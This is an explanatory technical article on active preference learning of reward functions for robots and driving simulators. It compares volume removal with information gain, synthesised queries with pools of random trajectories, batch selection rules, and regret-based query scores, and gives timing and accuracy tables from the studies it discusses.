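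In a further experiment that helps explain why synthesis did better, Sadigh let the algorithms choose ψ without having to find a pair of drives that would produce it. The algorithms performed better overall than when they had to find such a pair, and active choice still helped, but synthesis was no longer better than the discrete set. Sadigh's explanation is that the set now only had to cover the space of feature differences, which has far fewer dimensions, and that searching a list has no local optima to get stuck in.

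The discrete set therefore probably did worse because of how its drives were spread, as in the earlier example of steady acceleration. If so, a better generator might have closed much of the gap. The experiment is stronger evidence against the particular list Sadigh used than against lists in general.

The comparison covered the number of questions but not the time needed to produce each one. That time matters because the search is slow enough to keep a person waiting, as Bıyık and Sadigh later measured.

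### Ten questions for real people

Sadigh also ran a study to test whether people could use the method to arrive at a reasonable reward function. The study didn't compare synthesis with anything else. Each person answered ten questions, which is not many for five weights, so the system started from a reference belief instead of the uniform one.

The cosine measure could not be used with real people, because their true weights are unknown. Instead, each participant used a seven-point scale to rate drives that the system had optimised for three sets of weights: the ones it had learned from that participant, a slightly altered version, and a greatly altered version. The greatly altered weights served as a sanity check. The slightly altered weights were a harder test, because the learned weights would pass only if participants thought small changes made the driving worse.

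People preferred the driving produced by the learned weights. However, most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that the system can adapt to an individual. A system that gave everyone sensible average weights could have earned much the same ratings. Sadigh attributes the similarity to limitations of the features and the simulator. The reference belief may also have contributed, because the system started with the same belief for everyone and had only ten answers from each person to change it.

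### Two identical drives

*Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık and colleagues, proves that two identical drives get the highest possible volume removal, although a choice between them reveals nothing. Under the exact logistic model, p(A | w) and p(B | w) add up to 1 for every w, so the two terms in the score add up to 2 − 1 = 1, and the smaller one can't be greater than 1/2. Identical drives reach this maximum because ψ = 0 gives each answer a probability of exactly 1/2. Their information gain is 0 because, whichever drive the owner picks, Bayes' rule halves the belief everywhere and rescaling restores the original belief.

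The same thing happens with more options. For a query with K trajectories, the version of volume removal that averages over the answers has a maximum of 1 − 1/K, and K identical trajectories reach that maximum.

The theorem in *Asking Easy Questions* calls the identical pair "the global solution", which is slightly too strong. An example in the same paper shows that a question also scores 1/2 when half the belief firmly predicts "A" and the other half firmly predicts "B". The flaw in volume removal is that it gives this question, the best one, the same score as the identical pair, which is worthless. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later version of the work, corrects the wording to "a global solution".

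*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) describes the failure as affecting any set of trajectories with similar features, not just exact copies. The household robot's choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second is an example.

The exact score gives no guidance in choosing the first question. The starting belief is uniform over a ball, so it gives every vector w the same weight as its opposite, −w. The probability of answer "A" under w equals the probability of answer "B" under −w, so each answer has an average probability of 1/2 for every possible pair of drives. Every question therefore gets the maximum score, and the gradient is zero everywhere.

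Sadigh's guarantee doesn't help either, because it concerns the volume removed, and a system can satisfy it without learning anything about the owner. Suppose a system asks ten times about a pair of identical trajectories. Each answer halves the unnormalised belief, so ten answers remove 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or 99.9%, of the volume. No strategy can do better on average, because a single question removes at most half of the remaining volume on average.

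### Why the earlier method worked anyway

The 2017 system did learn, so something must have kept it from choosing identical drives. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice because the optimisation is non-convex. The search misses the global optimum and stops at another question, which may well be more informative.

Under the exact model, the queries for which both answers are predicted to be equally likely form a surface in the space of feature differences, and ψ = 0 is one point on it. A gradient search that starts from a random pair of trajectories stops when it reaches this surface, and it is very unlikely to do so at exactly ψ = 0. Every query on the surface scores 1/2, so the search finds a query that scores as high as ψ = 0, but the score does not guide it towards the informative ones.

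The approximate factor, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), offers a simpler explanation. When the two drives are identical, the factor is 1 for either answer, so neither answer removes anything and the question scores 0, the lowest possible score. If the system used this factor to compute scores as well as to update the belief, as the notation in the thesis suggests, the search would have tended to avoid identical drives.

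The difference is easy to see with the belief from the earlier example, which assigns equal probability to an owner who cares only about speed and one who cares only about distance.

| ψ | Volume removal, exact factor | Volume removal, approximate factor | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 bits |
| (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 bits |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 bits |
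| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
| (3, 3) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 bits |

With the approximate factor, volume removal ranks these five questions in the same order as information gain. It also gives the system some guidance on the first question. When the belief is symmetric, the score is (1 − E[exp(−|w·ψ|)])/2, which grows as ψ gets longer, so the system looks for two very different drives.

The two scores agree here partly by luck, and they won't agree on every question. The approximation was meant to speed up sampling, and it happens to repair the score because its probabilities don't add up to 1. The proof about identical drives assumes probabilities that do add up to 1, so it applies to volume removal as the theory defines it, not to the formula that Sadigh's algorithm uses.

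Her simulation would also have hidden the problem because she describes the simulated owner as an ideal user who compares drives using the true reward function. Such an owner can always tell 4.9 metres per second from 5.1, so hard questions cause no errors and halving the range each time is an excellent strategy. The weakness of volume removal appears only when people make mistakes on close comparisons.

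### How much information gain helped

Bıyık and colleagues tested both scores on simulated people who do make such mistakes. The four tasks were a simple linear system with three controls, the driving simulator, the object-tossing robot, and Fetch, a mobile robot whose arm reaches for an object among obstacles. For each task they drew 100 sets of true weights at random and simulated people's answers with the logistic model.

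To save time, the researchers generated a pool of 500,000 pairs of trajectories from uniformly random actions and picked every question in the main experiments from it. Using a pool also tests volume removal severely. If volume removal avoided bad questions because searches failed to find them, scoring the whole pool removes that protection.

Information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks, measured by the same cosine as in Sadigh's experiments. It also led to fewer wrong answers, in which a simulated person picked the trajectory that was worse by their own weights. The table shows the average number of wrong answers per run. In a second set of runs, people could also answer "About Equal". The last two columns give the wrong answers and "About Equal" answers for those runs.

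| Task | Wrong, volume removal | Wrong, information gain | Wrong / equal, volume removal | Wrong / equal, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 / 11.4 | 1.1 / 6.3 |
| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 / 11.0 | 1.7 / 9.0 |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 / 10.7 | 1.3 / 8.8 |
| Fetch | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 / 11.3 | 1.6 / 9.1 |

Without the "About Equal" option, information gain led to between 31% and 53% fewer wrong answers than volume removal. The difference was largest among the early questions, when the system has few other answers to learn from, which probably explains part of the faster learning. Information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than questions chosen uniformly at random. Volume removal therefore produced more wrong answers than random choice, because it favoured questions that people find hard.

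Offering "About Equal" improved both scores. The researchers suggest this is because people are no longer forced to guess and because the answer is itself informative. To separate the two effects, they reran the system and made it ignore "About Equal" answers. Learning slowed in the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks but hardly changed in the linear system, so the answers carry useful information.

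The extra option also means that an identical pair no longer has the highest possible volume removal, as Bıyık and colleagues point out, but the pair still scores close to the maximum. They set the smallest perceptible difference to 1. With that value, a person who sees two identical drives says "About Equal" with probability 0.46 and picks each drive with probability 0.27. The pair then scores 0.64 on the averaged version of volume removal, where the maximum for three answers is 0.67. For the two possible owners in the example above, the very informative question (3, −3) scores only 0.59, because "About Equal" is an unlikely answer and the predicted probabilities are therefore less even. Volume removal would still choose the identical pair.

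Bıyık and colleagues then repeated the comparison without a pool, searching the continuous space of actions for each question. Information gain again led to faster learning, with and without "About Equal", in the linear system, driving and tossing. They left out Fetch because optimising over its action space required too much computation. The robot receives 19 control inputs for each trajectory, compared with five for the car. So the advantage of information gain doesn't depend on having a pool, at least in the three tasks they tested.

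We can't infer from these results how much the 2017 system would have gained from the change. *Asking Easy Questions* uses the exact probabilities in its formula for volume removal, while Sadigh's algorithm uses the approximate factor, and the table of five questions above suggests that the approximate version may be considerably better. The approximate version would have been a useful third method in the comparison.

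### What people said about the questions

Fifteen people took part in a study with the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve in a study with a real Fetch robot. Each person first ranked the features, described in plain language, to encourage them to answer consistently. They then answered 30 questions in each task, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, in random order and without knowing which was which. The other settings matched those of the main simulations, so these questions also came from a pool.

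After each question, people used a seven-point scale to rate how easy it was to choose. They found the questions chosen by information gain easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also said whether they could tell the two options apart. Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't distinguish, and information gain avoided this. The difference was statistically significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005).

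At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, people compared two new trajectories, one optimised for the weights learned through information gain and the other for those learned through volume removal. They significantly preferred the information-gain trajectory in both tasks (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this comparison for Fetch because optimising a trajectory would have taken too much computation. Using a pool of queries lets a system ask questions without optimising trajectories, but trajectory optimisation is still needed afterwards for the robot to act on what it has learned.

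This is better evidence that hard questions are a real problem than the simulations are, because the simulated people made mistakes according to the same formula that information gain uses to predict those mistakes. Real people may not follow that formula. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person.

### Knowing when to stop

The system can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example to reflect the time it takes to answer, and stop when the result is negative for every remaining question. Exact volume removal couldn't support such a rule on its own, because a pair of identical drives always scores 1/2, however much the system already knows.

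The stopping rule depends on the best available query, so the search method matters. With a finite pool, the system can score every query and be sure when none is worth asking, whereas a gradient search may get stuck and miss one that is. The paper's guarantee for information gain, which has the same ln(1/ε) form as Sadigh's, also assumes a finite set of queries.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that the stopping rule is optimal because information has diminishing returns, so later questions can't make up for a loss now. But their proof fixes the later questions in advance, while a real system can decide whether to continue after each answer. Suppose the system assigns 99% probability to the speed lover and 1% to the distance lover, and the only available question is one that each owner answers according to their preference 95% of the time. Its information gain is 0.037 bits, so if a question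 costs 0.04 bits, the system stops under the rule. Yet a surprising answer, which has a 6% chance, would raise the probability of the distance lover to 16% and the next question's information gain to 0.42 bits. Asking once, and continuing only after a surprise, has an expected net value of about 0.02 bits.

The rule still worked well in the simulations. The researchers gave lower costs to questions in which one feature differed much more than the others, since these may be easier to interpret, and used 100 simulated people to set the overall level of the cost. They then tested the rule on another 100, and in all four tasks it stopped the questions close to the point where information gained minus total cost was highest.

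## Robot queries picked from 500,000 random samples

Sadigh's system makes the person wait while it synthesises each query. Bıyık and colleagues report that participants in a later study by Palan and colleagues raised concerns about the speed of such a system. In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh cut the average time per query from 79–189 seconds to about 4–5.5 seconds by choosing ten queries at a time from a pool of 500,000 random ones. Most of this speedup probably came from choosing ten at a time rather than from using the pool.

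### Why ten searches find the same query

When a system asks one question at a time, each answer changes the scores, so the next search usually ends at a different query. Within a batch, the scores stay the same because no answers have come in, so ten searches maximise the same function and many of them end at or near the same peak. Bıyık and Sadigh said they left continuous search because a small change to the controls hardly changes the score, so the optimiser can return ten near-copies of one query.

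A pool doesn't solve this problem by itself, but it makes variety easy to enforce, because the candidates are a list of ψ vectors and the system can compute the distance between any two. A system could instead synthesise all ten queries together, with a penalty for similarity, but in the driving task it would have to adjust 200 control values at once.

### Four rules for choosing a batch

The pool contains far too many possible batches of ten queries to search, and scoring even one batch exactly means considering 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore score each query separately, keep the 200 best (the top 0.04% of the pool), and compare four simple rules for choosing ten of those.

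To see how the rules differ, suppose the system must pick two queries from three candidates. X scores 0.72, Y scores 0.71 and is nearly identical to X, and Z scores 0.40 and is very different from both.

Greedy selection takes the highest scores, so it picks X and Y, and the owner answers almost the same question twice.

Medoid selection groups the candidates by the distances between their ψ vectors, with one cluster for each query needed, and picks the most central member of each cluster. Here the clusters are {X, Y} and {Z}. The method ignores scores at this stage, so it may pick Y instead of X.

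Boundary medoid selection keeps only the candidates on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the candidates. It then clusters them in the same way. The selected queries lie further out and are usually further apart.

Successive elimination finds the two candidates closest to each other, deletes the one with the lower score, and repeats until the required number remain. In the example, it deletes Y and keeps X and Z. Going from 200 candidates to ten takes 190 deletions.

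Medoid selection, boundary medoid selection and successive elimination compare queries by the distance ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖. Swapping drives A and B turns ψ into −ψ and leaves the question unchanged, but ψ and −ψ are as far apart as two vectors of that length can be. The rules would treat them as very different queries, so a batch could include the same question twice with the options reversed. Using the smaller of ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖ and ‖ψᵢ + ψⱼ‖ as the distance would fix this.

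### How long each query took

The table gives the average seconds per query in the 2018 paper and the 2024 journal version by Biyik and colleagues. Lunar Lander simulates a Moon landing, Swimmer simulates a swimming robot, and Mountain Car simulates an underpowered car that has to climb a hill.

| Task | Synthesis, 2018 | Successive elimination, 2018 | Synthesis, 2024 | Successive elimination, 2024 |
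|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 | 36.4 | 3.2 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1 | 69.4 | 3.4 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8 | – | – |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 | 146.3 | 3.2 |
| Tossing | 149.3 | 3.9 | 46.2 | 3.2 |
| Fetch | – | – | not feasible | 3.7 |

At the 2018 speeds, producing 150 questions for the tossing task would take more than six hours by synthesis and about ten minutes by successive elimination. The four batch rules' times differed by no more than half a second in every 2018 task, so most of the time must go to the steps they share, sampling the belief and scoring the pool.

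For the batch methods, Biyik and colleagues (2024) timed a whole batch of ten questions and divided by ten to get an average time per question. A person would therefore wait about half a minute and then answer all ten without a pause.

Synthesis couldn't produce Fetch queries in a reasonable time because Fetch has so many controls. Each trajectory has 19 steps with seven controls per step, so a pair has 266 control values, compared with 20 for driving and 48 for Swimmer. When queries were picked from a pool, a Fetch query took only about half a second longer than a driving query.

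### How many queries the system needed

Bıyık and Sadigh compared the methods with a version of Sadigh's cosine measure. In the linear test system, where simulated people make mistakes, synthesis needed the fewest queries. Successive elimination came next, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection, and all of them beat random queries. Greedy selection was significantly worse than the other three batch rules (p < 0.05). The p-values are probably too small, because the tests combined results from ten runs at nine different numbers of queries, and measurements from the same run aren't independent.

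Synthesis did poorly on Lunar Lander and the tossing task, which Bıyık and Sadigh attribute to non-convexity. The tossing task gives this explanation some support. A pair of tosses has only eight control values, the fewest of the robot tasks, so the number of dimensions can't be the main problem. The main problem could be that the score has several peaks, since there are two baskets.

Ten people also answered 150 questions each in the driving and tossing tasks, all chosen by successive elimination. The system learned sensible driving after about 70 questions and reasonable tossing after about 100. Unlike Sadigh's study, this one found clear differences between people. Three participants preferred a different basket from the rest. Some preferred a long throw that missed to one that landed in the wrong basket, because it was at least an attempt at the right one. In the driving task, one person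 preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The study shows that the system can learn individual preferences, but because it had no comparison method, it doesn't show that the system needs fewer questions than another would.

### Batching or the pool?

The two systems in the speed comparison differ in two ways. The slow system synthesises one query at a time, and the fast system picks ten at a time from a pool. Neither paper reports results for a system that picks one query at a time from the pool.

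Bıyık and Sadigh concede that this could bias the computation times, but say the sampling that builds the pool is easy to run in parallel. They also argue that a one-at-a-time system would still be slow with a pool, because it would have to run the adaptive Metropolis algorithm and search the pool for every question. In 2024, Biyik and colleagues kept the point about the Metropolis algorithm and added that a batch system scores the pool only once for every ten questions.

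This is a good defence of batching, but it doesn't show how much the pool contributed. The 2024 timings allow a rough estimate. To choose a greedy batch, the system samples the belief once, scores the pool once and takes the ten best queries. Choosing only the best query should take about as long, because it requires almost the same work. For driving, that is 28.5 seconds, compared with 36.4 seconds for synthesis.

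| Task | One synthesised query | One greedy batch of ten | Speed-up from the pool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 36.4 s | 28.5 s | 1.3 times |
| Tossing | 46.2 s | 28.8 s | 1.6 times |
| Lunar Lander | 69.4 s | 30.3 s | 2.3 times |
| Swimmer | 146.3 s | 28.7 s | 5.1 times |

Batching speeds up each task by another factor of ten. The estimate assumes that the recorded times include sampling the belief for both methods. The 2018 times give a similar range for the speedup from the pool alone, about 1.5-fold to 5-fold.

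Bıyık and colleagues expect that picking queries from the pool one at a time would need fewer queries than their best batch method, but they call it "too slow". Half a minute per question is an annoying wait, but it's shorter than the wait for the synthesis they did test. For the one-at-a-time experiments in *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues used 100 samples of the belief instead of 1,000, which reduces the computation needed to score a pool about tenfold.

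These times exclude building the pool. Half a million pairs require up to a million simulated trajectories, or about 17,000 per question if one person answers 60 questions. That is close to the 22,000 simulations per question in the earlier example of synthesis without derivatives. But the pool's simulations run before anyone is waiting, and every later user can reuse them.

The difference in the number of queries is harder to explain. In the linear system, random controls cover the feature space evenly and the search is fairly easy, so synthesis probably needed fewer queries because it could use each answer before choosing the next query. On Lunar Lander and the tossing task, the batch methods probably needed fewer because searching a pool can't get stuck in a local optimum. Picking queries from the pool one at a time in all three tasks would test both explanations.

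### What the convergence theorem assumes

Bıyık and Sadigh's theorem about volume removal can't establish whether a random pool contains a good enough query, because it assumes that the pool contains one as good as the best in the continuum. Greedy selection and successive elimination both keep the pool's highest-scoring query, since successive elimination deletes a query only if a neighbour scores higher. The proof applies Sadigh's result for single queries to that query and assumes that the other nine queries in the batch contribute nothing.

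The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the size of the pool or on how well it covers the feature space. Greedy selection and successive elimination have the same guarantee, although greedy selection did worst of the four rules in the linear system. The two medoid rules don't have it, because the central member of a cluster may not be the best one.

The assumption may be almost true, because a pool of 500,000 random pairs very likely contains one that splits the belief almost evenly, which is all that exact volume removal rewards. But a pool can match the continuous query space on volume removal and still lack the most informative questions.

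### What changed by 2024

The 2024 journal version replaces volume removal with information gain because of the failures described in *Asking Easy Questions*. The change also corrects the formula for a whole batch. The 2018 paper maximises the entropy of the answers given w, the person's weights. Taken literally, this is the uncertainty that remains about the answers when the system already knows w, so ten pairs of identical drives would maximise it. The journal version maximises the information that the ten answers together give about w.

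It also adds a fifth batch rule, which Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, had introduced. A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over subsets that favours subsets with dissimilar members. For a batch of two queries with scores q₁ and q₂, and with the settings used in 2024, the probability is proportional to

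q₁² q₂² (1 − S²), where S = exp(−‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity S is 1 for identical ψ vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, and σ sets the scale. If σ = 1 and, in the earlier example, X is 0.14 from Y and 3 from Z, the formula gives 0.005 for X and Y and 0.083 for X and Z. The second pair is therefore about 16 times as probable, despite Z's much lower score. Successive elimination considers only which of two neighbours scores higher, whereas the DPP rule also considers how much their scores differ.

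Finding the most probable batch exactly is NP-hard, so the system adds one query at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the probability most. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues extended the convergence theorem to this rule, arguing that each batch starts with the highest-scoring query. But in their driving task, the best setting gave the scores no weight once the system had narrowed the pool to its top 200, so a batch need not start with the highest-scoring query. The 2024 article gives the scores the same weight in every task and omits the theorem.

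Biyik and colleagues tested the rules on 100 simulated people per task, who all answered without errors. The DPP rule did significantly better than every other batch method in driving, tossing, Swimmer and Fetch (p < 0.005), while successive elimination did best on Lunar Lander. They also tried to maximise the information from the whole batch directly, using simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse batch to escape a local optimum. Given no more time than the slowest of the other rules, simulated annealing did worse than successive elimination on every task except driving, where the two were comparable. So even on a finite list, optimising the right objective directly can work worse than a simple rule when search time is short.

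The DPP rule looks even better when learning is plotted against time. In the four minutes plotted, the system can produce 80 driving questions in eight batches with the DPP rule, but only six questions by synthesis. However, these plots use simulated people, who answer instantly. If a robot's owner takes ten seconds per answer, ten questions take about 130 seconds with the DPP rule and 460 with synthesis, so its speed advantage falls from nearly 13 times to less than four.

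The article's only study with real people is the one from 2018, which used successive elimination and volume removal. All the evidence for combining the DPP rule with information gain therefore comes from simulated people who never make mistakes.

### A predefined set as the standard planner

The pool also became the standard option in APReL, the Python library by Bıyık and colleagues. A researcher supplies a simulator and a function that computes a trajectory's features, and the library searches a predefined set of trajectories for the best query. It offers all five batch rules and one-at-a-time selection, so researchers could use it to run the comparison missing from the two batch papers.

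Some query scores in APReL would normally require a planner, a program that computes the best trajectory for a given reward function. The disagreement score, for example, selects two weight vectors that are both plausible but disagree strongly. A planner would then compute the best trajectory for each, and the person would compare the two. APReL skips this computation by choosing the trajectories from the predefined set.

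Searching a finite set is fast, but it makes the set's contents more important. Information gain can work with bad drives, but the disagreement score requires the best drive for each weight vector, and a set of random drives may contain nothing close to those. Researchers can replace the set with their own planner, and can also substitute their own optimiser, query score or batch rule.

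## Trajectories computed from candidate reward functions

A pool of random drives may contain none that the owner would want, and a search that maximises a query score can produce a drive that hardly looks like driving. An intermediate method searches over reward functions for a good question. It samples plausible reward functions from the belief, uses a planner to compute the best trajectory for each, and asks the owner to compare the results. Every option the owner sees is therefore optimised for a plausible goal, as with the disagreement score in APReL.

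The simplest version chooses questions without scoring them. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, draw two reward functions at random from the belief, compute the best policy for each (a policy is a rule for choosing an action in any state), run both, and ask the person which run was better. Early on, the two policies usually differ a lot. As the belief narrows, both approach the policy the person wants. For a simplified answer model, the paper proves that the average shortfall of the policies the method tries tends to zero.

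Sadigh's "non-active" comparison method also drew two weight vectors from the belief, and it learned much more slowly than the methods that scored their questions, so it seems worth choosing the pair more carefully.

### Likely weights that are far apart

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, choose the two weight vectors from the belief samples by maximising

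p(wᵢ) p(wⱼ) + μ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

The product is large when both vectors are plausible. The distance is meant to make the two drives different enough to tell apart, and μ sets the balance between the product and the distance. The rule resembles "query by disagreement", a 2012 method by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli.

This part of the search covers a finite list of pairs of sampled vectors. Scoring a pair requires computing one product and one distance, with no simulation. The system then runs a continuous search to find the best trajectory for each of the two chosen vectors. It uses L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, to adjust the car's controls until the reward w·φ(ξ) stops rising.

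Maximizing a reward is easier than maximizing a query score because the search adjusts one drive at a time, with half as many controls, and each step uses one weight vector instead of the whole set of samples. The reward can still have several peaks, so Katz and colleagues run the search from ten random starting points and keep the best result. If a single run had a 30% chance of finding the highest peak, ten runs would find it about 97% of the time.

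They argue that their method produces more realistic questions. They show a pair of drives that maximises information gain. In one, the car repeatedly crashes into the other vehicle, and in the other it leaves the road and reverses. The owner's answer would help show how they weigh collisions against staying in lane, but neither drive is realistic. The pair that their own rule chooses looks much more like ordinary driving. This is a single example, and the paper doesn't compare how fast a system learns from the two kinds of question.

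An earlier paper, *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019), explains why the problem arises. Katz et al. wanted realistic landings for air taxis, but had no data because air taxis were not yet flying. A trajectory optimised for volume removal need not land the aircraft, and a landing requirement is difficult to write into the volume removal score but easy to write into the reward. They therefore fixed a large reward for landing and used the expert's answers to set only three penalties, for acceleration, jerk and speed near the ground. With this reward, they could expect every policy they showed the expert to land the aircraft.

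Without such precautions, optimised behaviour can be unrealistic. In the 2021 study, 15 licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen by the two-part rule and 75 from a standard set, also made of optimised drives. One driver often chose drives in which the car went backwards. A car that reverses neatly along its lane earns a high reward if nearly all the weight is on staying in lane.

The distance part of the rule may also come to outweigh the belief part, because p here is the unnormalised belief, which shrinks with every answer. A weight vector that gave each of 50 answers a probability of 0.9 would have an unnormalised belief of about 0.005, and the product for two such vectors would be about 0.00003. Distances between vectors shrink much more slowly. Unless μ shrinks too, the rule eventually chooses the two samples furthest apart, which are often among the least plausible.

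### The regret score

Two weight vectors can be far apart and still have the same best drive. Suppose an owner's weights on speed and on distance to other cars are a and 1 − a, and the traffic allows three drives: a fast one with features (5,2), a moderate one with (4,4) and a cautious one with (2,5). The fast drive is best when a is above 2/3, the cautious one when a is below 1/3, and the moderate one in between. The weights a = 0.7 and a = 1 are far apart, but both lead to the fast drive, so the owner would see it twice. The weights a = 0.3 and a = 0.4 are closer together but lead to different drives.

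Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, found the same pattern in the driving simulator. They drew 3,000 weight vectors at random and compared each with a true one. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting drives clustered around a few values.

Their score therefore measures what it would cost to confuse the two reward functions. Let P be the best drive for weights w_P and Q the best for w_Q. The regret of P under w_Q is the share of the achievable reward that the owner loses by getting P when w_Q is true:

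r(P, w_Q) = 1 − R_Q(P) / R_Q(Q)

Here R_Q is the reward computed with w_Q. In the example, an owner who cares only about distance gets 2 from the fast drive and 5 from the cautious one, so the regret is 0.6. The weights a = 0.7 and a = 1 have no regret under each other. The system picks the pair with the highest value of

p(w_P) p(w_Q) [r(P, w_Q) + r(Q, w_P)]

Because the belief multiplies the regret, an implausible pair can't win merely by being extreme, and there is no μ to set.

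For driving, Wilde and colleagues drew 200 weight vectors and computed the best trajectory for each before asking the first question. They count 40,000 pairs, or 19,900 if order is ignored and no trajectory is paired with itself. They compared this approach with choosing pairs by information gain from the usual 500,000 random pairs, using ten questions and 200 simulated runs per task.

In the standard driving task, the two methods performed about equally well by the end. The regret score was ahead between the second and eighth questions, and information gain was slightly ahead after that. With more features added, the regret score brought the typical loss of reward close to zero by the eighth question, while information gain still had a median loss of about 5% after ten questions.

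In the third task, a mobile robot crossed a space with 18 zones that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable for robot traffic. Choosing questions by regret score led to the right path in nearly all runs after five questions, while choosing them by information gain still left an average error of about 15% after eight. The two methods learned the 19 weights equally badly, so the robot could behave well with quite inaccurate weights.

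The change of score probably mattered more than the change of pool. In the robot task, both methods chose from the same sets of 5 to 32 optimal paths. In the driving tasks, information gain performed the same with the optimal drives as with random pairs. The pool still matters in some settings, because information gain did very badly in the robot task with a pool of random paths.

Questions with high regret should also be easy to answer, since the two options differ a lot in reward for at least one plausible owner. In the standard driving task, the simulated owners answered these questions correctly with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for questions chosen by information gain. With the extra features, the figures were 0.96 and 0.92. No real people took part, and Wilde and colleagues name a user study as future work.

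### Questions about the difference between two policies

The person doesn't have to see the candidate behaviours. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) uses them only to determine what to learn about the reward. The method keeps a few policies, usually five, each the best for a reward function drawn from the belief. It picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then selects the available query that is expected to reduce that uncertainty most. The query might be a comparison, or a request to rate a short clip or a single state.

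The paper illustrates this with a robot that collects food but doesn't know which foods its user likes. Either of two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. The difference in reward between the routes is therefore the value of the apple minus the value of the corn. If these values are independent and each has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces that variance to 1, while a rating of the cherry leaves it at 2. The robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn, whereas a system that tries to learn the whole reward function asks for all four.

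Lindner and colleagues model the reward with a Gaussian process, which assigns a joint normal distribution to the rewards of any set of states. The variances then have exact formulas, so the system can score every question on a list without sampling.

The advantage was small in the driving simulator, where the possible questions were all pairs of optimal drives for 200 sampled reward functions. It was much larger in a simulated corridor, where a robot had to walk or swim to a goal and stop there. The simulated expert rated clips of its movement. The table gives the shortfall in reward after 20 questions, with the approximate running time in brackets.

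| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 (2–3 hours) | 15 (2–3 hours) |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 (2–3 hours) | 17.2 (2–3 hours) |
| Candidate policies, recomputed for every question | 2.4 (40 hours) | 2.2 (40 hours) |
| Candidate policies, computed once | 7.6 (20 hours) | 12 (10 hours) |

The reward in the corridor has separate weights for each of the 13 cells, so a system that tries to learn all of them spreads its questions along the whole corridor. Questions built from the candidate policies' trajectories concentrate on the places the robot currently reaches, which shift forward as it learns to walk. As in the regret experiments, the better policies didn't require a reward function that was more accurate overall.

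A version with a neural-network reward had more mixed results. After 1,400 simulated comparisons, it was ahead on average over eight standard movement tasks, but it did worse than random questions in a few of them, including HalfCheetah, the only task on which the researchers had tuned the method's settings. They suspect that much of the variation came from which clips were available as questions.

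The same paper re-tested the regret score on driving and got worse results than the original. Wilde and colleagues hadn't published their code, so Lindner and colleagues couldn't establish why. Lindner's group did have to change the formula, which used a ratio of rewards, because the ratio makes no sense when rewards are negative. If the best drive has a reward of −1 and another has −2, the worse drive's regret is 1 − (−2)/(−1) = −1, which wrongly ranks it above the best drive. On the advice of Wilde's group, they used the difference in reward instead.

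### A pool and a synthesiser on the same springs

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, by El Hasnaouy and colleagues, compares a pool strategy and a synthesis strategy on one system of three objects joined by springs. A controller pushes the outer two objects to bring all three to rest. Its objective is a weighted sum of squared positions, speeds and forces, and the weights have to be learned from preferences.

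The May 2026 study began with ten controllers with random weights. From each of 20 starting states, two of these controllers produced a pair of trajectories, and a simulated person said which was better. The researchers made a pool of 280 more pairs in the same way, so the pool too contained only behaviour that some candidate objective had produced.

The simulated person always preferred the trajectory with the shorter settling time, which is the number of steps until the objects stay close to their resting positions. If the times were equal, they preferred the one with the smaller peak force.

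The pool strategy scores a pair by multiplying uncertainty by diversity. If p is the predicted probability that the person picks the first trajectory, the uncertainty is 0.5 − |p − 0.5|. This equals the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is what volume removal computes when the belief consists of a single objective. Like volume removal, it is highest for identical trajectories. To correct for this, the diversity term adds the distance between the two trajectories to the pair's distance from the nearest labelled pair.

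The synthesis strategy picks a new starting state far from the earlier ones. From there, it runs the latest learned controller and another chosen at random from the collection, presents the two trajectories for comparison, and retrains. The new controller then joins the collection. Unlike Sadigh's method, the strategy doesn't search for the most informative pair.

Each strategy added 20 questions to the first 20. Using 200 starting states, the researchers then compared the resulting controllers with one trained on all 300 labelled pairs.

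| Controller | Labels | Average settling time | Longest settling time | Preferred to the 300-label controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 300 | 8.86 | 17 | – |
| Pool | 40 | 8.48 | 13 | 101 of 200 |
| Synthesis | 40 | 9.55 | 19 | 98 of 200 |

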